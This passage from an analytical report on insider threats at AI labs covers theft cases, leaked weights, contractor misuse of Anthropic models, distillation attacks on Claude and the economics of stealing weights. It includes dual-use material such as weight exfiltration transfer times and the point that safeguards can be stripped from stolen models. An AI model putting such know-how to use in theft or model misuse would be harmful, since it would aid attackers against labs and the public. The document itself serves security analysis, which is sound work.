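Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

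The documents described the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer to train and run AI models. They did not include the weights of any model. Like the infrastructure code Aleynikov took from Goldman Sachs, they covered the part of the system that a start-up could most easily reuse.

While still working at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

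According to the March 2024 indictment, Google first detected one of Ding's transfers in early December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told the company's investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying that he had deleted them. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads, the first of them about 19 months old. Like the banks that believed Kerviel and Adoboli, Google had accepted an explanation without checking what else the employee had done.

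In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. On August 20 a judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft counts, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft and did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

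Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's presentations, which stressed that China's national policies favored AI, and to his application to a talent program run by the Shanghai government. In the application, he wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. This is better evidence of a link to the state than prosecutors had against Renopharma, whose founders they never charged with espionage. But any founder seeking public money in Shanghai would have had reason to write the same thing.

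Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on an investment firm called MiraclePlus that backs Chinese start-ups, and on three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. The law behind the sanctions applies to anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of US trade secrets, so the government did not need the espionage verdict. The law lets the government hurt a company that American courts can't easily reach, but only if the company wants American money.

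### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, and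 cameras recorded him near it on several dates.

On October 5, after OpenAI had found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) also reports an allegation that, on the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

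Prosecutors also rely on Alfozan's queries to OpenAI's software. Before the recorder appeared, he allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An assistant that can search a company's documents saves a dishonest employee a lot of time, but it can also leave investigators a record of questions unrelated to the employee's job.

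*Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Alfozan was allegedly often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. The day after his arrest, his wife and son left the country on tickets paid for by a Saudi military official.

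His lawyers say he bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. The job offer is also weak evidence of spying, since Saudi Arabia is openly recruiting AI engineers and must have made similar offers to many of them. The tickets for his family are harder to explain as recruitment, but they show what Saudi officials did after the arrest and are little evidence of what he was doing before it.

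It is still unclear what Alfozan took, if anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these allegedly include discussions of possible trade secrets. But the recorder behind the television had supposedly been there only since about September 28. If both dates are right, most of the recordings must have come from another source. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

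*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The loss could still be serious, because an algorithmic secret can be short enough to explain in a meeting, and a recording could contain one even if the speaker never opened a file.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of safeguarding intellectual property from foreign threats, and the FBI's director called such work a counterintelligence priority, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The offense they did charge doesn't require them to prove who was going to listen to the recordings, so a guilty verdict would leave open whether he acted for Saudi Arabia, for a future employer or for himself.

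That gap has already affected his detention. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on October 19, troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate offering to pay the entire bond. On November 24 he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished.

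Prosecutors then asked another judge to send the engineer back to jail, and a hearing is scheduled for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has complied with all the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

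Some former employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people told Reuters, whose story AsiaOne carried, that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security for years. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of unrelated projects. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps its most sensitive work separately, and that its recent actions show its security program works. The company had begun to tighten its systems before the recorder turned up. An executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to one of Reuters' sources.

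### Two lawsuits over departing employees

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and copied confidential files about Grok, xAI's chatbot, before he resigned. According to xAI, he admitted at a meeting that August to taking files and covering his tracks, but the company later found more material on his devices. This is xAI's own account of the meeting. A federal judge temporarily restricted Li's work on generative AI for OpenAI, but an order of that kind only limits possible harm while a case continues, and does not decide whether anyone stole anything.

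xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, while giving xAI a chance to amend it, because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI. Even if an engineer takes files on the way to a new job, the former employer still has to show that the new one encouraged it or used the files. Jane Street would have faced a similar problem with Millennium if their case had gone to trial.

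A hardware employee left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. In a dispute with Apple, OpenAI alleges that on his last day at OpenAI, June 2, 2026, he sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The files allegedly included images of the device, manufacturing data and information about suppliers. OpenAI also claims that he presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple managers.

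Apple denies the claims. It says its internal review found no evidence for them and no OpenAI files where the employee stored his work. Its lawyers add that the phone numbers OpenAI identified don't match the one he used for work at Apple. These points bear more on whether Apple received the files than on whether he took them. He could have sent files to himself and never shown them to anyone, or told colleagues what he remembered without using a file.

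Each company has reasons to make the other look bad. OpenAI made the allegation in October, three months after Apple sued it and several former Apple employees for allegedly taking secrets to help OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI denies that too. None of these files concern an AI model. Any electronics company has secrets about suppliers, finishes and coatings, and an AI lab takes on the same exposure when it starts making devices.

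### People with limited access

AI companies often let people they don't employ use or study a model. These people are also insiders, and they were responsible for most of the known leaks of model weights.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them, and Meta lost control over who could use the models. The leaker, who was never publicly identified, was presumably either an approved applicant or someone who had got the files from one. Meta still released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023, with some conditions on use.

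The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed copy of an older model, and Mistral had marked the copy so that the company could recognize a leak. Mensch reacted mildly, suggesting that the user might credit Mistral.

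Both leaks involved real weights, but neither company was treating the model as its most valuable secret. Meta was already giving LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mistral had shared the older model quite widely. The two cases show that weights can leak from any organization that holds a copy, but they are poor evidence of how well a lab protects a model it keeps entirely on its own computers.

A person can also misuse a model without copying it. Anthropic pays outside companies for *data labeling*, in which workers rate or write text that helps train its models. In April 2026, it learned from an outside tip that a few of these contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was among its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, which Anthropic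 disclosed that August.

The contractors could use this route for several weeks, including about two weeks in which it gave them access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and says that nobody took weights, reached customer data or broke into its core networks. The contractors gained the use of a powerful model, which is closer to unauthorized trading than to stealing code, because they exploited access that came with their jobs and lost it as soon as the company cut them off. They did keep whatever they had learned from the model's answers.

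A bigger weakness on the same platforms was that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any of their traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic had left vetting them to its vendors. The mistake also turned off the filters' usual records, so Anthropic had another Claude model search the transcripts for dangerous material. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

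That is reassuring about the conversations, as far as an AI search can be trusted to flag the right ones, but less so about Anthropic's ability to notice such problems. The company concluded that other similar issues were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

The clearest public case of alleged sabotage was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's AI model. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports of damage to thousands of chips were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The claim gives some idea of what ByteDance thought the interference had cost, but a company suing for damages has an incentive to claim a high figure.

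### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

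The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with the group. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

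The two accounts contradict each other less than they may seem to. OpenAI could have authorized Korbak to work with METR but still had rules about what he could send and how. He could have broken one of those rules, and the company could still have punished him more harshly than someone whose work was less inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge this because it isn't public what information the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to it, or how OpenAI had treated similar breaches before.

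In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about poor security.

The law gives researchers in this position limited protection. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover disclosures to METR, which is neither a government agency nor a lawyer, and a worrying test result may not involve a violation of law. Counting the three researchers as a case of insider harm would mean accepting one side's version of events.

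### Has an insider taken a flagship model's weights?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an insider stole the weights of a leading lab's closed flagship model. The known cases involve other things:

| Case | What the insider took, used or damaged | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data-center software | Theft conviction, under appeal |
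| Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly, recordings of meetings, and photographs and uploads of files | Awaiting trial |
| Li, xAI | Allegedly, files about Grok | Allegations in a civil suit |
| Employee who returned to Apple | Allegedly, more than 100 files about a device | Allegations in a civil suit; Apple denies them |
| LLaMA leak, Meta | Weights that Meta shared with approved researchers | Leak is public; leaker unknown |
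| Miqu leak, Mistral | Compressed weights of an older model | Confirmed by Mistral |
| Contractors, Anthropic | Use of models outside their work | Disclosed by Anthropic |
| Intern, ByteDance | Interference with training | ByteDance's account |

This does show that nobody has taken a flagship model and published it. Thousands of people would have downloaded the weights within days, as they did with LLaMA, and the lab could not have kept it quiet. It is much weaker evidence against theft by someone who wanted to keep the model private. A foreign intelligence service could run a stolen model on its own computers for years without giving outsiders reason to suspect it.

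The number of labs is also too small for the absence of cases to prove much. Suppose there have been five leading labs over four years, or 20 *lab-years*, and that each lab suffers an average of *r* such thefts a year. If a fraction *p* of thefts becomes public, the chance of seeing no public case is *e*^(−20*rp*), which stays above 5% as long as *rp* is below about 0.15. If every theft became public, a rate of one per lab every seven years would therefore be consistent with the record. If only one in five did, the rate could be as high as three per lab over the four years. These are upper limits, not estimates. The true number of thefts may well be zero, but the public record is consistent with either zero or several.

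*p* is probably well below one. Google missed Ding's first uploads for 19 months, and Anthropic heard about its contractors from someone outside the company. A lab that discovers a theft has the same reasons as any other company to say nothing, and the FBI may ask it to stay quiet, as the government did with Genentech.

Labs may not be telling each other about insider incidents either. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what AI security needs most. The participants ranked better sharing of information and incidents second, behind only a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They wanted trusted channels through which labs, other companies and the government could report incidents. They would probably not have ranked this so high if such channels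 already worked well. So one lab could have caught an insider without its competitors or the public learning anything from it.

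## How portable, valuable and long-lived is the secret in each sector?

An insider at an AI lab could carry off anything from a one-sentence idea to a terabyte of weights. Five measures help to compare these with the secrets of the older sectors:

1. *Size*: how many bytes or pages the secret takes up.
2. *Value density*: its value divided by its size.
3. *Completeness*: how little else a thief needs in order to use it.
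4. *Shelf life*: how long it stays useful to whoever holds it.
5. *Reversibility*: whether the owner or a court can undo the loss.

### How long does it take to copy a model?

The learned numbers in a model are called parameters, and the size of its weights follows from how many there are and how precisely the lab stores them:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

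Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a real example. It is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), or about 0.56 bytes each. They take up so little space because the company stores the weights in a four-bit format, which uses half a byte per parameter, according to the model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The remainder is probably scaling information and some parts kept at higher precision. Sending Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours on the slower connection and 21 minutes on the faster one.

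RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Aleynikov's 18 megabytes of trading code would take about a second and a half to send at 100 megabits a second. A trillion-parameter model is more than 50,000 times larger, and few employees have an ordinary reason to send that much data out of the company. A lab can slow the transfer further by limiting outgoing data.

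Defenders have a chance to notice a large theft, as Citadel did with Pu's files, but they can easily miss it, as Chung's employers did with a house full of paper. A security team that reads its alerts every morning would learn of a 13-minute transfer long after it finished. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a lab has to watch portable drives as well as its internet connection.

Defenders don't have even that chance with algorithmic secrets. OpenAI's o1 was the first *reasoning model*, and the central idea behind such models fits in about 100 characters: let the model reason at length, and reward it when its final answer to a checkable problem is correct. The idea is public now, but while it was secret, anyone who understood it could have passed it on in conversation.

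### What else does the thief need?

Stolen weights are close to a finished product. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of *GPU-years* (one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year), whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The thief still needs enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3 needs at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes each, which would fit in one or two servers.

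A thief who steals a model's weights gets that model, but not the training data, methods or staff that will produce the lab's next one.

An algorithmic secret is useful for future models but is much less complete, because a rival still needs engineers, data and a great deal of computing power (*compute*). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that even a lab that instantly understood a competitor's methods would need perhaps three months to train a new model with them. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works, even after hearing about other labs' ideas. This suggests that a detailed record of failed experiments could be worth more to a rival than the idea itself, as it can be in drug development.

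Secrets in the older sectors vary just as much in what a buyer needs to use them. Trading code needs market data, exchange connections and money to trade with. A drug process needs a factory, clinical trials and regulatory approval. A weapon design needs an industry that can build it and often someone to explain it, which may be why China paid Gowadia to design a nozzle in person. The exploits that Williams sold are an exception among defense secrets, because a buyer with some skill can use one almost immediately.

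### What is the secret worth?

The value of a model's weights is usually given as the cost of training them. RAND gives reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By June 2026, large training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper cites an Epoch AI projection that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

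These figures cover one successful training run. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute labs pay for goes to experiments, so the training cost leaves out much of what the lab spent learning how to build the model. But the training cost can also exceed what a thief saves, because a rival who waits a year may be able to train an equally good model for much less.

Development cost is a broader measure because it includes failed attempts. It ranges from roughly $10 million for a trading system to more than $1 billion for a GSK biologic. But the owner would have spent that money even without a theft.

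Courts calculate loss as the harm a defendant caused or intended, to the extent the law allows it to be counted. That figure can be far below the development cost, and in the GSK case it was $0.

Measures of a secret's value can differ widely even for a single theft. The estimated loss to Williams's employer was almost nine times the most that the Russian broker agreed to pay him. Neither figure includes the harm to people whose devices the broker's customers might break into. Harm to third parties would also matter a lot if a dangerous model's weights were stolen, and it would not appear in the lab's accounts.

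### How long does it stay useful?

The best evidence on how long trading signals stay valuable comes from signals that became public. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period each paper studied, the returns from trading on these characteristics were on average 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop could be due to luck in the original data. The further drop suggests that investors read the papers and reduced the profits by trading on them.

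Publishing a trading signal reveals it to everyone at once, while stealing it may add only one competitor. A stolen signal should therefore lose its value more slowly, unless the thief trades on it heavily. That fits the Citadel manager's estimate of months or years. Jane Street claimed a much faster decline, but no court tested whether Millennium had caused the decline.

Drug secrets can last for decades. A US patent normally runs for 20 years from the application. Separate rules keep copies of a new conventional drug off the market for at least five years after approval, and copies of a biologic for 12. During those periods, the owner has sales to protect. Manufacturing knowledge can stay valuable after they end, because a company that wants to sell a copy still has to learn how to make it. Genentech's Pulmozyme had been on the market for nearly 20 years when Xanthe Lam began downloading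 documents for JHL. But the identity of a new compound may stay secret only until the company's own patent application is published.

Weapons can stay in service even longer. The B-52 bomber has flown with the US Air Force since 1955, and the Air Force plans to keep it into the 2050s. The B-1, whose manuals Chung sent to China, has been in service since the mid-1980s. A weapon's secrets stay valuable for at most as long as it is in service, and they can lose value sooner because engineers replace parts and opponents learn from watching it in use. An exploit may last for years or become nearly worthless in a day, depending on when the software's maker fixes the flaw.

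AI models lose their lead much faster. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggests that Kimi K3 cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

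The lag is longer for *cyber* abilities, the skills of finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, reports that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's own cyber index as of October 2026.

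All these estimates depend on which tests researchers choose. A developer can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it as capable in general, so the true lag is probably somewhat longer than the shortest estimates. The estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release. An insider could take the model earlier, which would add to the lag the weeks or months the lab spends on testing before release.

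### The 4.6-month halving time

A rival can also catch up by training its own model, and that gets cheaper as methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

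*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, the halving time is about 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). If a model costs $200 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $33 million in a year, $6 million in two years and $1 million in three, even if computers got no cheaper.

The estimate is rough. It rests on three families of Meta's models, which separately give annual reductions of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, or halving times of about six, five and three months. Ho and colleagues trust the twentyfold figure least. Their full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold.

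The price also falls only for developers who know the better methods. These methods spread quickly. Epoch AI notes that several labs produced reasoning models within months of o1, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But a lab that kept its methods secret for longer would also keep its old weights valuable for longer, because other developers would find them harder to match.

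### The measures compared

The sizes and values in this table are rough, and where no source gives a number, the table states the assumption. An insider could take more or less than the amounts shown.

| Secret | Size | Value density | What else the thief needs | Shelf life | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading code | 18 MB (Aleynikov's uploads) | 56 cents a byte (court documents: $10 million to build a system) | Data, exchange connections, capital | Months or years (Citadel manager) | Partly, by a court order or a new strategy |
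| Drug manufacturing procedures | 500 MB (assumes 500 documents of 1 MB) | 24 cents a byte (prosecutors: $120 million for four Genentech drugs) | Factory, trials, approval | Up to 20 years or more (Pulmozyme) | Often, if a court acts before sales begin (JHL) |
| Military designs | 3.6 GB (Gong's 3,600 files, assuming 1 MB each) | 0.1 cents a byte (plea agreement: $3.5 million) | An industry that can build them | Decades (B-52, B-1) | Only by redesigning the equipment |
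| Exploits | 8 MB (Williams's eight, assuming 1 MB each) | $4.40 a byte (employer's $35 million loss) | Some skill | Until the flaw is fixed | Yes, by reporting the flaw, which ends the owner's use too |
| Model weights | 1 TB (assumes a trillion parameters at one byte) | 0.05 cents a byte (assumes $500 million, from CNAS's "hundreds of millions") | Servers and the architecture (RAND) | About 4 months in general ability (Epoch AI), 4 to 7 in cyber (AISI) | No, once copies are out of reach (AISI) |
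| Algorithmic secret | 100 bytes (assumes one sentence) | $500,000 a byte (assumes it saves 10% of a $500 million run) | Compute, engineers, perhaps 3 months of training (Epoch AI) | Months after a model that uses it comes out (Epoch AI) | No |

The values per byte combine development costs, training costs and estimated losses, so only very large differences between them mean much. Weights have the lowest value per byte in the table, about a thousandth that of trading code, even though the whole file is worth more than anything else listed. A thief therefore has to move a lot of data for every dollar gained. An algorithmic secret is worth far more per byte, and at most labs far more people will know a few of these secrets than will ever handle a complete set of weights.

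The table also shows that courts can help more with some secrets than others. JHL had to destroy its cell lines, which a company can't quickly recreate from scratch. A judge can order someone to delete model weights, but nobody can be sure that no copy remains, and no order can make an engineer forget a method.

### Do stolen weights age too fast to matter?

Guarding weights against commercial theft may well be hardly worth the cost if anyone can download an equally capable model within a few months. A company that stole a newly released model, then spent several months setting it up and finding customers, could be selling something its customers could get for free. The free models are real substitutes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's revenue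 growth came from.

The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. A model loses customers when a better one appears, but it doesn't get worse at attacking a computer network. Its targets may get harder to attack as people fix flaws, but the fixes often come slowly, and an old model stays useful to an attacker as long as some targets are out of date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

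The lab also cannot withdraw or correct a stolen copy of the weights, or cut off the thief's access as it could an abusive customer's. AISI describes the risk from releasing the weights of a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible", because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. A thief could do the same.

A model theft can't be undone, but the harm it adds depends on when someone would have published an equally dangerous model anyway. If that was six months away, the theft brings the danger forward by six months, but the permanent part of the harm would have happened regardless. Defenders lose the time in between, which AISI calls a preparation period, when they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. This period is most valuable after a sudden advance. In April 2026 AISI saw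 two of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its measured lag could not be used to predict when open-weight models would match them.

Developers may also stop publishing their best models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of favoring closed releases and that Meta has wavered on whether to release its weights. If no equivalent model were freely available, a stolen copy would give the thief an advantage until rivals trained something as good.

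Model weights need very strong protection from the end of training until an equally capable model is freely available. At current lags, that is usually less than a year, compared with decades for the design of a bomber. A lab that protects its weights throughout this period can worry less about its older models. If its security is six months late, however, its most dangerous model may go without that protection for the entire period.

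### Imitating a model by querying it

A rival can get part of a model's value without an insider through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies lawfully distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill someone else's model by sending it huge numbers of questions, often against the owner's terms of use. A biosimilar maker similarly buys the original drug and measures it, but outsiders cannot query a trading firm's code.

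In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the labs, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

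CNAS quotes an estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At about four bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about as much data as a large model's weights. Size helped the defenders here too, because Anthropic noticed the campaigns partly from the volume and repetitiveness of the questions. But Anthropic sent every answer as part of its normal service, so it had to tell the suspicious customers apart from the rest.

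CNAS argues that even a third of this volume is orders of magnitude larger than the set of examples DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. By CNAS's own numbers, though, a third would be only about 8 to 20 times as large. The split was also far from equal. Assuming the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be only about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is weak evidence that it depended on Claude.

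In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further, writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports.

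Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but not by the factor of ten that separates many Chinese labs from the leaders. Distillation works less well for small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Measuring the benefit for a frontier model would mean training it twice, with and without another model's answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to do this.

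Distillation makes stealing the weights of a released model less attractive, because a rival can reproduce many of the model's abilities by training on its answers, without recruiting anyone. It doesn't work on a model the lab hasn't released, and it reveals little about how the lab trained a model or which experiments failed. A rival that wants any of this still needs an insider or has to hire an employee away from the lab.

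## How freely can staff move to a rival, and does it increase theft?

A lab that wants a competitor's methods can hire someone who knows them, and that person can lawfully bring much of what they know. Employers have several ways to slow such moves, but California, where most of the leading American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce the strongest ones.

### The legal tools

A *non-compete* is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. It is one of six common tools, which differ in what they restrain and what the employer must find out before it can act.

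| Tool | What it does | What the employer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Bars revealing or using the employer's secrets | What the person told the new employer |
| Non-compete | Bars work for a rival after the job ends | Where the person works |
| Garden leave | Keeps a departing employee on the payroll but away from work | Where the person works |
| Non-solicitation clause | Bars a leaver from recruiting former colleagues | Who approached whom |
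| Deferred pay | Cancels shares or bonuses if the employee leaves too early | Only that the person left |
| Inevitable disclosure | Lets a court block a job that would require using secrets | How closely the new job resembles the old one |

Employers like non-competes because they are easy to police. A former employer can see that an engineer has joined a rival, but may never learn what the engineer said there.

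Garden leave has a similar effect, but the person remains an employee with salary and benefits, as Nelson Mullins' *Florida Revamps Laws Governing Garden Leave and Noncompete Agreements* (2025) explains, and so still owes the employer loyalty. Under a non-compete, the job has ended and the former employee may get no pay.

Under the *inevitable disclosure doctrine*, an employer can ask a court to keep a former employee out of a job that would "inevitably" require them to use trade secrets. The employer does not need a non-compete or proof of wrongdoing. In the best-known case, in 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade, for about five months because he knew PepsiCo's plans for its own sports drink.

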